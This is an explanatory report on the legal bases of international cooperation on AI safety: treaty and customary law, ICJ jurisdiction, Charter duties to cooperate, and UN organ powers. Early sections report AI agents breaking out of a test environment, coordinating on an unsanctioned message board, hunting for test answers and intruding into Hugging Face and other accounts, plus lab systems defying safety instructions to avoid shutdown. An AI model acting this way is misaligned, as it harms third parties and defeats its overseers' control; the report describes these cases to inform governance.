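# Multilateral cooperation on AI safety: its legal bases and the enforceability of commitments

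## International law and AI risks: the basic terms

International law is the body of rules that governs how states deal with one another in areas such as trade, the sea, diplomacy, war and pollution. Governments have recently begun to ask what it requires of them, or could require, when the danger comes from artificial intelligence. Most of the concern is about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and the agents that developers build from them, which use software tools to plan and act towards a goal with little or no human oversight. Much of the difficulty arises because international law mainly binds states, while private companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models. The rest arises because a state can make a legally binding commitment that no one is able to enforce.

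### Risks that one state cannot remove

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 scientists that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, described the main dangers of AI in a preliminary report in July 2026. One danger is misuse. The Panel warns that AI may let private actors with little expertise do harm in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. Borders give little protection against such harm. One frontier model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program used around the world, and an attacker who knew of such a flaw could try it on machines in any country. Likewise, the spread of a pathogen made with a model's help would not depend on which country's company had trained the model.

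AI can also cause harm that nobody intends. Loss of control means that a system acts against the instructions of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop it. The Panel found that reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and it cites laboratory tests in which systems broke their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. It also expects accidents among connected systems, because agents that adapt to one another may miscoordinate, conflict or collude in ways that testing each agent alone could miss. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, said in a United Nations release (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or through malicious users. Laboratory tests are somewhat contrived, so a sceptic could discount them more easily than an incident that occurred in July 2026.

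OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. To measure the most they could do, it ran them with reduced safeguards in an environment without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found flaws in that environment, reached the internet, exchanged messages on a board that no person had set up for them, and searched for the answers to their test. The search took them into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, though nobody had directed them there. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the decisive alert until 19 July. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents the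 next day and said so publicly on 21 July. The agents had also got into four accounts on four other services.

OpenAI could have known about the problem sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI says that an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and messages on the board in late May. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked for it and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July. Outsiders' knowledge of the preceding weeks therefore depends largely on what OpenAI has chosen to disclose.

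Both companies have their headquarters in the United States, so this was mainly a matter for American law. It could easily have involved other countries' laws, because the agents were looking for test answers and the servers' location made no difference to their search.

If the United States had banned such tests outright, the ban would have removed the risk at OpenAI's laboratory but not elsewhere. OpenAI predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon reach comparable capabilities. The company has some interest in saying so when explaining its own accident, but The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their models during testing. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download and alter the model, and a national ban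 does not apply to copies abroad. The Panel judges that after publication the developer has almost no ability to prevent misuse.

Competition makes the problem worse. A government that holds its own companies back bears the burden at once, shares the safety benefit with everyone, and risks a rival using the time to get ahead. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI argues that coordinated action on shared standards could avoid this race to the bottom. Most states cannot choose whether to compete. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models and those in China 35, against 13 in the rest of the world. The US and Chinese governments therefore have authority over the developers of nearly nine in ten of these models, and either could reduce the danger considerably by acting alone, though it could not remove it.

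### Where international law comes from

No world parliament passes laws for states, so to find out whether a rule of international law exists, lawyers usually start from Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, which decides disputes between states. The article sets out what law judges should apply. Its drafters wrote it in 1920 for the Court's predecessor (International Court of Justice, 2019), but its use has long since extended beyond guiding judges. According to Malcolm Shaw's textbook *International Law*, lawyers widely recognise its first paragraph as the most authoritative and complete statement of the sources of international law.

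The article lists treaties first, calling them "international conventions". A treaty is a written agreement between states or international organisations that is governed by international law, even if its title is "pact" or "protocol". It binds the states that join it and generally no others. If twenty states agreed by treaty to test every frontier model before release, a state that had not joined would have no obligation under the treaty to do the same.

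Customary international law consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow them in the belief that the law requires it. Governments send condolences when a foreign leader dies, but they do so out of courtesy, so no legal rule results. They also refrain from arresting foreign diplomats, and because they believe the law requires this, the practice binds even states that have signed no treaty on the subject. States have had little time to form a practice specific to frontier AI, so customary law applies to AI mostly through older, more general rules, such as those about harm to other countries.

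According to the Peace Palace Library's *General Principles of Law*, judges turn to general principles of law where neither treaty nor custom governs a matter, and develop them by adapting principles from national legal systems. A familiar example is the rule that parties must act in good faith. Article 38 also lists judicial decisions and the writings of scholars, but only as aids to working out what the rules are.

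Much of what people call AI governance is not a source of international law, including developers' safety policies, technical standards and summit communiqués. States can later turn such texts into law by copying their wording into a treaty. Custom can also form if states follow the texts for long enough in the belief that they are legally obliged to.

### Consent, and courts that have to wait for it

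These sources rest on the consent of states. A state chooses which treaties to join. Custom is a partial exception because it can bind a state without its written agreement. But custom also develops from what states do, and a state that persistently objects while a rule is forming can usually avoid being bound by it.

International courts also need consent. The Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict (ELAC, 2023) calls this a major difference from national legal systems: no court or tribunal can hear a dispute between states unless every party has validly consented. A handbook by the International Court of Justice (2019) describes the ICJ as the only court with "both general and universal jurisdiction", meaning that any UN member may use the Court and that the Court may take up any question of international law. Both states in a dispute must still accept the Court's jurisdiction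 under Article 36 of its Statute. They can do so by referring the dispute to the Court together, by belonging to a treaty that names the Court in advance, or by each filing a declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction towards any other state that does the same.

A claimant may combine these routes. When Nicaragua sued Germany over arms supplies to Israel, it relied on the two states' declarations and on a clause in the Genocide Convention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)*.

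Lawyers call the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction "compulsory" when it rests on states' declarations, although states choose whether to make them. Karsu (2026), in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ’s Compulsory Jurisdiction*, counts 75 states that accept it, most recently Iceland. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* does not list China as a participant, and it lists the United States in brackets, which mark a declaration that has ended. No state can therefore use this route against either of the two countries whose companies develop almost all the leading AI models.

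States that accept the court's jurisdiction can later narrow that acceptance. In August 2023, Canada replaced its declaration with one that requires a claimant to give six months' written notice before suing and lets Canada add new exceptions at any time, effective immediately. If a state gave notice that it planned to sue over an AI accident, Canada could therefore exclude AI accidents before the case was filed. *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) treats the change as an effective withdrawal.

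International law also has no general police force. The UN Charter gives the Security Council powers to act against threats to peace, but when a state breaks an ordinary commitment, the injured state has to respond itself, within legal limits.

### Binding and enforceable

In international law, whether a commitment is binding is therefore a separate question from whether it is enforceable, though people can mostly treat the two as one in national law. A commitment is binding if breaching it is a legal wrong. It is enforceable if some court, body or state can, both lawfully and in practice, impose a consequence for the breach. A commitment can meet either test without the other, though a non-binding commitment that meets the second is better called "effective" than "enforceable", for a reason that the security standard example below shows.

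| | Real consequences for ignoring it | Few or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | A World Trade Organization ruling before December 2019 | The duty to cooperate in the Biological Weapons Convention |
| **Not binding** | A security standard that buyers insist on | The joint declaration on frontier AI of September 2026 |

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the main treaties on trade. States that join agree in advance that other members may bring complaints against them. Until 2019, a state that lost such a case could appeal to a standing Appellate Body, and if it lost again and did not comply, the winner could get permission to raise tariffs against it. The United States lost an appeal over its steel tariffs in November 2003. The European Union had retaliatory duties ready, and President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs that December. In December 2019, the Appellate Body no longer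 had enough members to hear new appeals because the United States had blocked appointments. From then on, a losing state could leave a ruling unresolved by filing an appeal that nobody would decide. The trade rules were still just as binding, but the means of enforcing them had weakened.

Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 legally obliges the parties to consult one another and to cooperate in solving problems that arise under it. A duty to cooperate requires states to work together in good faith towards an aim, but it does not require them to reach agreement, so a state that attends the meetings and concedes nothing has probably not broken it. The Convention also has no inspectorate or court of its own to rule on whether a state has complied. In 2022, Russia invoked Article V with allegations about laboratories in Ukraine, and the parties met in Geneva but did not reach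 agreement.

ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, is not legally binding by itself, but many large customers will not buy from a software supplier without a certificate under it, so suppliers pay for the audits. A supplier that ignores the standard commits no legal wrong, but it loses those customers' business. If a customer writes the standard into a contract, it becomes binding between the two parties under national law. The commercial pressure lasts as long as buyers care about certification and have another supplier to turn to. The second condition is harder to meet in frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers.

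On 21 September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the European Union issued a joint declaration on frontier AI. The Straits Times reports that it calls on companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and on UN members to explore an international institution that would set standards and enable verification. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he supported it because the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards will need international cooperation. That is a good reason to seek commitments, but this declaration cannot be enforced, because it is a political declaration, a text that states or companies endorse without intending to create legal obligations. A signatory that does nothing further breaks no law, and the United States and China did not sign.

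In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Oweke argues that existing AI principles, standards, regional laws and even a framework convention suffer from limited scope, exclusivity, the lack of an enforcement mechanism, or some combination of these. Making more of these texts binding would not by itself correct any of those faults.

### Reaching companies through governments

International legal duties usually fall on states. Article 34 of the ICJ's Statute allows only states to be parties before the Court, so neither Hugging Face nor any government could have sued OpenAI there. There are exceptions to the general pattern, such as international criminal law, which binds individuals, and the many investment treaties that let foreign investors bring claims against governments. Neither requires AI developers to test their models safely.

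Yet developers make most of the decisions that safety depends on. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that 91% of notable models in 2025 came from the private sector, and that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards, access and the threshold for release. Those firms also largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. The UN AI Advisory Body, an expert group, described the result in its 2024 final report: "Compliance often rests on voluntarism".

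An international rule therefore binds an AI laboratory only once a government applies it through domestic law. For example, a hypothetical treaty might require developers to contain dangerous tests securely. The United States would have to join it, and Congress, or a regulator with the necessary powers, would normally have to turn it into a domestic rule for developers. An agency would then need the right to inspect test environments and staff able to assess them. The agency could fine OpenAI, or a court could order it to stop, only after these steps. If the United States joined the treaty but Congress did nothing, the United States would be in breach of its obligations to the other parties, but OpenAI would not have broken any law.

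The Panel finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so many governments could not carry out inspections even if they had passed the right statute. Rules also end up differing between countries when many legislatures have to pass them. Oweke argues that these differences already make it harder for governments and companies to work under shared rules on who is responsible when harm crosses a border.

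A country that hosts no frontier developer depends on other governments for most regulation of those developers. It can set conditions for AI products sold in its own market, but such rules would not have covered the model behind most of the July break-in, which was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

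## What the UN Charter requires of states on AI

International duties reach AI laboratories through governments, so the duties governments already owe one another matter even before they negotiate a new treaty. People who argue that states must work together on AI usually start with the United Nations Charter, a treaty with 193 member states, including the United States and China. Governments signed it in 1945, and it does not mention computers, so any duty concerning AI has to come from its general wording on cooperation, disputes and force.

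### The articles and whom they bind

Some articles of the Charter address the UN itself and set out its purposes. Others begin with "All Members", followed by "shall" or "pledge", and can place a duty on a government. Speakers on AI often do not distinguish between the two.

| Article | Content | Addressee | Duty for a member state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1(3) | Cooperation on economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems is a purpose of the UN | The UN | No, though it helps lawyers interpret other articles |
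| 2(2) | Good faith in fulfilling Charter obligations | Members | Yes, but only alongside another obligation |
| 2(3) | Peaceful settlement of international disputes | Members | Yes, once a dispute exists |
| 2(4) | No threat or use of force against another state | Members | Yes |
| 2(7) | No UN intervention in essentially domestic matters | The UN | No, it limits the UN |
| 33 | A search for a peaceful solution when a dispute could endanger peace | Parties to the dispute | Yes, by means of their own choice |
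| 55 | Promotion of solutions to economic, social, health and related problems | The UN | No |
| 56 | Joint and separate action with the UN towards the aims of Article 55 | Members | Probably, though the content is vague |
| 103 | Priority of Charter obligations over other international agreements | Members | No new duty, only a ranking |

Article 2(2) requires members to carry out their Charter obligations in good faith. The ICJ held in 1988, in a case between Nicaragua and Honduras, that good faith does not create obligations where none would otherwise exist. If the Security Council ordered members to report serious AI accidents, a government could not comply by sending deliberately useless reports. Without such an order, Article 2(2) does not require it to report anything.

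The articles on disputes also apply only when a dispute exists, which in law means that one state has made a claim and another opposes it. General alarm about another country's research does not meet that test. Even after a dispute has arisen, the parties choose how to settle it. Bolivia relied partly on Article 2(3) when it asked the ICJ to declare that Chile had to negotiate over Bolivian access to the Pacific Ocean. The Court ruled in 2018 that neither Article 2(3) nor Article 33 obliges states to choose negotiation over other peaceful means. These two articles therefore do not entitle a government to demand talks on AI safety.

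Article 2(4) is the clearest duty in the table, and it binds states that fear AI as well as those that build it. A government could not lawfully bomb a foreign laboratory's data centre on the belief that the laboratory was about to lose control of a dangerous system. The Charter's main exceptions to the ban on force are self-defence against an armed attack and action authorised by the Security Council. A private company's badly run experiment would not easily count as an armed attack.

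Article 103 has limited use for AI because it applies only where a Charter obligation conflicts with another agreement. If the Security Council ordered two states to share information, Article 103 would stop them from avoiding the order by agreeing to keep their research secret. But the Charter's provisions on cooperation do not require any specific step that another treaty could forbid.

### The pledge of joint and separate action

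Article 56 is the main basis for any argument that the Charter requires states to cooperate. In it, members "pledge themselves to take joint and separate action in co-operation with the Organization" to achieve the aims in Article 55, which include solving international health and related problems.

Boisson de Chazournes and Rudall (2020), in *Co-Operation*, examined the records of the San Francisco conference to find out what the drafters meant. Some delegations worried that the words "separate action" would invite interference in their domestic affairs, and others answered that the rest of the Charter protected them well enough. The British delegate understood the text as a pledge by each state to act on its own, to act with other states, and to cooperate with the UN. There is little sign that anyone objected to a duty to act, as opposed to a duty to refrain. Boisson de Chazournes and Rudall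 infer that states committed themselves at least to individual and collective diplomatic efforts, but concede that neither the Charter nor the drafting records define what those efforts must consist of.

UN bodies did little to fill the gap in the following decades. The United Nations' *Article 56*, a chapter of the organisation's own record of how it has applied the Charter, covers practice in the 1970s. It found only a few General Assembly and Economic and Social Council decisions that referred to the article, mostly in preambles. The chapter cautions that members may have had the pledge in mind when they wrote more generally of their obligations under the Charter.

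In one of those decisions, from December 1970, the General Assembly cited Articles 55 and 56 when it called on governments to encourage more international scientific and technical cooperation. Its aim was to spread the benefits of science to all peoples, and it did not apply the pledge to the dangers of a technology.

### The Friendly Relations Declaration and the general duty to cooperate

The General Assembly tried to spell out the Charter's basic principles in the Friendly Relations Declaration of October 1970. The wording of its passage on cooperation becomes weaker as it goes on. States "have the duty to co-operate with one another" in the various spheres of international relations, and they "shall" cooperate to maintain international peace and security and to promote human rights. The wording drops to "should" for cooperation in economic, social and cultural matters and in science and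 technology.

Boisson de Chazournes and Rudall trace the uneven wording to a compromise. Socialist and developing states wanted a general legal obligation to cooperate, while Western delegations were reluctant to imply that one existed, and the final text included wording that each side could cite. The delegations also disagreed about whether the principle applied to states outside the UN.

Under the Declaration, whether governments "should" or "shall" cooperate on AI depends on how the technology is classified. If frontier models are a matter of science and technology, governments only "should" cooperate. If a model that helps someone make a pathogen or disable a power grid endangers international peace, they "shall". The same model can plausibly fit both descriptions, and the Declaration contains no test for choosing between them.

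The Declaration is also a General Assembly resolution, so it binds states only to the extent that it restates the Charter or customary international law. The ICJ used it in that way in its 2019 advisory opinion on the Chagos Archipelago, which Britain had separated from Mauritius before Mauritian independence. The Court quoted the Declaration and concluded that all UN members must cooperate with the organisation to complete the decolonisation of Mauritius. But the Court was giving effect to the right of self-determination, which is already an obligation owed to all states. International law does not yet set a similarly definite result for states to achieve through cooperation on AI safety.

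Boisson de Chazournes and Rudall conclude that states certainly have a minimum duty to engage with one another, but that its content remains unclear. Particular fields of law define it in more detail. When Argentina sued Uruguay over pulp mills on the river between them, the ICJ linked cooperation to notifying the neighbour of a risky project, consulting it, and assessing the environmental impact. The court could be this specific largely because a treaty covered the river.

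The ICJ went further in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. More than 50 states and international organisations had stressed the duty to cooperate in their submissions, according to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog. The Court cited Article 1 of the Charter, reviewed treaties, declarations and its own earlier decisions, and held that the duty to cooperate in protecting the environment is customary law. A University of Auckland commentary quotes the Court's statement that cooperation is "not a matter of choice for States". Chatham House's *The ICJ’s climate ruling* (2025) concludes that the duty applies even to states outside the climate treaties. The customary rule binds states even though the opinion itself is not binding.

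This reasoning applies less readily to AI because it rested mostly on decades of environmental treaties and practice. In the text of the opinion that the United Nations published, only one of the 61 paragraphs on applicable law falls under the heading for the Charter. States have no comparable record on frontier AI, so a court asked the same question about it would have the Charter and the Declaration but much less of the practice that turned a general aim into a rule. The opinion does show that judges will recognise a duty to cooperate on a shared danger once enough of that practice exists.

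### How texts on AI use the Charter

UN officials began to link AI with the Charter in 2023. That July, Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the Charter's emphasis on protecting "succeeding generations" gave the UN a clear mandate to bring people together against long-term global risks, including AI. *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence*, a compilation by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), reproduces the passage. The Charter's preamble speaks of saving "succeeding generations from the scourge of war", and Guterres extended the phrase to technological risk. This is a reasonable argument that the UN may take up AI, but a mandate to convene meetings does not oblige members to attend them.

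At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, the UN Secretary-General said that the principles of AI governance must be based on the Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, according to UNRIC's *Secretary-General*, a report by a UN information office. His use of "must" carries political weight, but he has no power to create obligations for states. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at the summit was also political.

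States took up the theme in March 2024, when the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, its first resolution on AI. The preamble of a resolution gives background and reasons, in clauses that open with words such as "Reaffirming" and "Recognizing". The numbered operative paragraphs set out what the Assembly decides, requests or recommends. Lawyers use a preamble to interpret the operative paragraphs, and sometimes as evidence of what states believe the law to be, but they do not normally treat it as the source of an obligation.

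The first preambular clause of the draft *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024) reaffirms "international law, in particular the Charter of the United Nations". This makes it a little harder for a government to claim that AI is too new for existing law to apply. But the clause adds nothing to the Charter, and the resolution did not change states' duties concerning AI.

Another clause in the preamble may help the case for cooperation more. The Assembly recognises there that badly designed or malicious AI could increase the risk of accidents and of "compound threats from malicious actors". Governments that accepted this wording would find it awkward to argue later that AI risk is not an international problem.

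The resolution's operative paragraphs, where one would expect to find duties, use the verbs "resolves", "encourages" and "calls upon". The Assembly encourages states to promote measures for testing AI systems and reducing their risks before deployment, but adds "where appropriate" and refers to each state's national priorities and circumstances. A government that did no testing would therefore not breach this paragraph. The firmest passage calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law, but that obligation comes from human rights law, which already applied.

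The resolution's paragraph most directly about cooperation calls on states to help developing countries gain access to AI and its benefits. The resolution covers only non-military AI and treats safety largely as a condition for sustainable development. This places AI closer to science and technology, where states "should" cooperate under the 1970 Declaration, than to peace and security, where they "shall".

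The fifth guiding principle in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, is that AI governance "should be anchored in the Charter", in human rights law, and in other agreed commitments such as the Sustainable Development Goals. The body's members served in a personal capacity, and the report does not commit them to every point in it, let alone their governments, so the principle is poor evidence of what states believe the law requires. The body's proposals were also cautious. It recommended a policy dialogue in which participants would voluntarily share information about significant AI incidents.

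World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political declaration on digital technology, at a UN summit in September 2024. CAIDP describes it as the first universal agreement on the governance of AI. Its main result so far is two bodies that the UN set up in 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. These bodies may matter more for Article 56 than any citation of the Charter. In that article, members pledge to act "in co-operation with the Organization", which now has a forum on AI that they can join or stay away from.

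### The case that states must already cooperate on AI risk

Put together, these materials support an argument that current law already obliges states to talk to one another about AI risk. It goes roughly as follows:

1. UN members have pledged to act jointly and separately, with the UN, to solve international economic, social, health and related problems, and they must honour that pledge in good faith.
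2. Serious risk from frontier AI is a problem of this kind.
3. No state can solve it alone, so separate action does not fulfil the pledge.
4. States cannot act jointly without at least consulting one another and negotiating in good faith.

The conclusion is that every member must consult and negotiate on AI risk, though none has to sign anything.

AI risk is fairly clearly an international problem, since AI-assisted cyberattacks and pathogens can cross borders, and Article 55 expressly names health problems. The word "problem" also seems to cover dangers that have not yet caused large-scale harm. A narrower reading would prevent governments from using the pledge to prepare for a pandemic until people had fallen ill.

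A duty to take joint action only weakly supports a duty to negotiate. A government worried about AI-assisted pathogens might send experts to international disease surveillance programmes but decline to discuss its laboratories, and it would still be acting jointly against part of the danger. Article 56 does not specify which action states must take, so the argument gives them a duty to engage with the problem but does not determine what they must discuss.

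The argument above for a duty to cooperate rests on Article 56, in which members themselves make a pledge. Article 1(3) only helps to interpret that pledge. Critics could rightly object that Article 1(3) creates no duty on its own, since it lists the UN's purposes and doesn't require members to do anything. Boisson de Chazournes and Rudall report that some lawyers read Articles 1, 55 and 56 together as a binding obligation to cooperate. This is the better reading because it gives the word "pledge" its ordinary meaning.

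States can breach even a vague promise in the Charter, because such promises have a core and courts can recognise a violation of it. In 1971 the ICJ held that South Africa's policy of racial separation in Namibia was a flagrant violation of the Charter's purposes and principles, although the Charter contains no detailed code of human rights. Institutions can also make a vague commitment more precise by attaching a measurable figure to it. The UN committee that monitors economic and social rights has indicated that rich states can partly meet their duty of international assistance by giving 0.7 per cent of gross national product in development aid.

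The reply only partly works for AI. By 1971 the Universal Declaration of Human Rights had set out what respect for human rights involved, and the aid target came from years of negotiation at the UN. No agreed text specifies how much a state must disclose about a frontier model or how often it must meet its rivals. Until states write one, the core of the duty probably forbids little more than refusing to engage at all, and whether the duty requires anything beyond that is open to argument.

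Article 2(7) limits UN intervention in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", and governments may also argue that regulating companies is such a matter. But an invitation to consult is hardly an intervention, and the list of domestic matters changes over time. Kolb (2002), in *Article 2 of the Charter of the United Nations*, contrasts an older, loosely woven international law with a present order that aims to regulate social life at every level of governance. Once a company's model can damage computers or health abroad, supervising it is no longer purely the host state's concern.

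The pledge to cooperate would not let the UN impose a licensing system on American or Chinese developers. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, with an exception only for the Security Council's enforcement measures. The 1970 Declaration likewise requires states to conduct their economic and technical relations in line with non-intervention.

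### Refusing to talk, and talking without agreeing

Suppose a state with several frontier developers refuses every discussion of AI safety. It stays away from the Global Dialogue, leaves other governments' letters unanswered and gives no reasons. If the argument from Article 56 is sound, this state has probably broken the Charter, since it has taken no joint action on a problem it cannot solve alone. This is uncertain because there is so little UN practice under the article to cite. The state could also easily avoid the breach by holding private talks with one rival, or by explaining that it prefers technical exchanges to a UN forum. Either would defeat the accusation of total refusal. The United States has rejected global control of AI, but a government can do that and still take part in talks.

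A state that attends every meeting on AI but agrees to nothing has almost certainly not broken the Charter, because a duty to cooperate does not require agreement. A state has to do more where a specific rule of law requires it to negotiate. In the 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf cases, the ICJ held that negotiations must be meaningful, and that they are not if one side insists on its position without contemplating any change to it. A claimant could try to apply that standard to AI talks, but it would first have to show that the Charter creates an equally definite duty to negotiate, and then prove that the other government never considered changing its position.

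An accident changes the position somewhat. If AI agents from a laboratory in the first state broke into hospital systems abroad, the injured state could make a specific claim. If the first state denied it, the two would have a dispute, which they would have to settle peacefully. If the dispute were serious enough to endanger peace, Article 33 would require them to seek a solution, and the first state could no longer ignore the letters. It could still propose an inquiry or mediation instead of direct negotiation. The injured state could not threaten to bomb the laboratory to get a faster reply.

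## What the General Assembly and the Security Council can decide

The Charter's pledge to cooperate is vague about AI partly because no UN organ has spelled out what it requires. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, can discuss almost any aspect of AI but can only make recommendations. The Security Council, which has 15 members, can make decisions that every UN member must obey, if none of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) vetoes them.

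### The General Assembly's powers

Article 10 of the Charter lets the Assembly discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to members. Article 11 applies this power to international peace, but requires the Assembly to refer any question that calls for action to the Security Council. Under Article 12, the Assembly may not make recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it. Article 13 lets the Assembly start studies and encourage the development of international law, and Article 14 lets it recommend peaceful ways to resolve situations that harm relations between states. None of these articles allows the Assembly to order a government to test frontier models. Its binding decisions mostly concern the UN's own affairs, such as how much each member pays towards the budget.

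A recommendation can still start a process that ends in binding law. In December 2016 the Assembly voted to convene a conference on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and 122 states adopted the text the following July. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty. If the Assembly opened talks on an AI treaty over American and Chinese objections, the result could easily be a treaty that neither country joins.

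The Assembly can also ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change, and no state can veto the request. It could ask what states must do to cooperate on frontier AI, and the judges could then explain what Article 56 requires. They might not say much, because they would have little state practice to draw on.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The Assembly can create new bodies, and in August 2025 it set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel's members serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military field. Under the founding resolution, the Panel's summary reports are to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel can therefore tell governments that methods of controlling autonomous systems are unreliable,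 as it did in its first report in July 2026, but it is not supposed to recommend which laws to pass. It has no right to enter a laboratory or demand a developer's test data.

In February 2026, the Assembly approved the Panel's membership by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. A large majority can thus create an AI body against the wishes of the country with the most developers, but it cannot make that country's companies cooperate with the body.

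The Panel may also publish short thematic briefs between its yearly reports. In September 2026 it published one on the Hugging Face break-in, two months after the incident, which is quick for a UN body. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*, the brief concluded that the incident gave no assurance that people can reliably keep such systems under control. Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the Panel called for stronger protections, which is about as close to a prescription as its mandate allows. The brief created no duty for OpenAI or for the United States.

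The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and other groups discuss AI governance. It ends with a summary by its co-chairs, so delegations do not negotiate a text that could commit them to anything. The first meeting took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the Panel's report was meant to give the governments there common evidence to work from. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries.

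Tony Oweke, who helped secure the creation of both bodies as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that this summer's events were unlikely to change anything material at the UN in the short run. Governments can review the two bodies, and perhaps give them more power, only in 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, any member can still propose a new Assembly resolution on AI, as the United States and China have both done. Oweke also complained that companies call on governments to work together but have not participated meaningfully in UN discussions of AI. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, suggested that the UN take on the more modest job of detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them, so that each country need not build its own system. The Assembly could recommend such a system at any time, but requiring states to report to it would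 take a treaty or a Security Council decision.

### How the Security Council makes a binding decision

Suppose that agents from one country's laboratory shut down hospitals in several others, and that some governments want the Security Council to order every state to control such tests. The matter would go through these steps:

1. A member asks for a meeting. If another member objects, nine votes out of 15 settle whether the item goes on the agenda. The veto does not apply, because Article 27 exempts procedural matters.
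2. Under Article 39, the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. This finding opens the powers in Chapter VII of the Charter.
3. The Council chooses measures. Article 41 covers those that do not use armed force. It lists trade sanctions and the cutting of communications as examples, but the Council can choose others.
4. The resolution needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. By long practice, which the ICJ accepted in 1971, a permanent member that abstains does not block it.
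5. Under Article 25, all UN members must carry out the decision, including those that had no seat at the table. Article 103 then gives this duty priority over their other treaties.

Whether a Security Council resolution binds states depends partly on its wording. A paragraph in which the Council "decides" that states "shall" do something normally creates a duty, while one that "calls upon" them to do it usually does not.

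Article 39 gives the Council wide discretion because the Charter does not define a "threat to the peace". In September 2014 the Council found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was such a threat, although it was not a military one. An AI accident with serious effects in several countries would fit that precedent fairly well. A risk that has not yet done large-scale harm would fit less clearly, but the Council has also treated terrorism and the spread of weapons as general threats, without waiting for a particular attack.

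The veto is much harder to get around. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain only on decisions about peaceful settlement, so the country that hosted the laboratory, if it were a permanent member, could veto binding measures under Chapter VII in its own case. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met within ten working days of any veto to debate it. A 1950 resolution also lets the Assembly recommend collective measures when the Council is deadlocked, but neither procedure can replace the vetoed measures.

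Article 99 also allows the Secretary-General to bring to the Council's attention any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace. António Guterres invoked it over Gaza on 6 December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed a draft resolution demanding a ceasefire. Article 99 can therefore put an issue before the Council, but a resolution still needs the same votes to pass. Nobody has needed Article 99 to get a discussion of AI, because four Council presidents have each arranged one.

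### The Council's meetings on AI, 2023 to 2026

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023 (United Nations, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Council that the few companies leading the AI race could not be trusted to guarantee the safety of their systems (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can’t be trusted*). He asked for better ways to test models for dangerous capabilities and flaws. China said that the technology must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people (The Straits Times, *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*).

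The United States arranged the second meeting, on 19 December 2024, as the main event of its own presidency, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken was due to chair it, according to a United Nations transcript. The Security Council's official record lists the subject under "Maintenance of international peace and security", a general heading that the Council uses for many themes, and placing AI under it is not a finding under Article 39.

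South Korea's president chaired a Security Council open debate on artificial intelligence on 24 September 2025. Guterres used the debate to repeat his call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said that the only way forward was "resilience", according to a United Nations summary.

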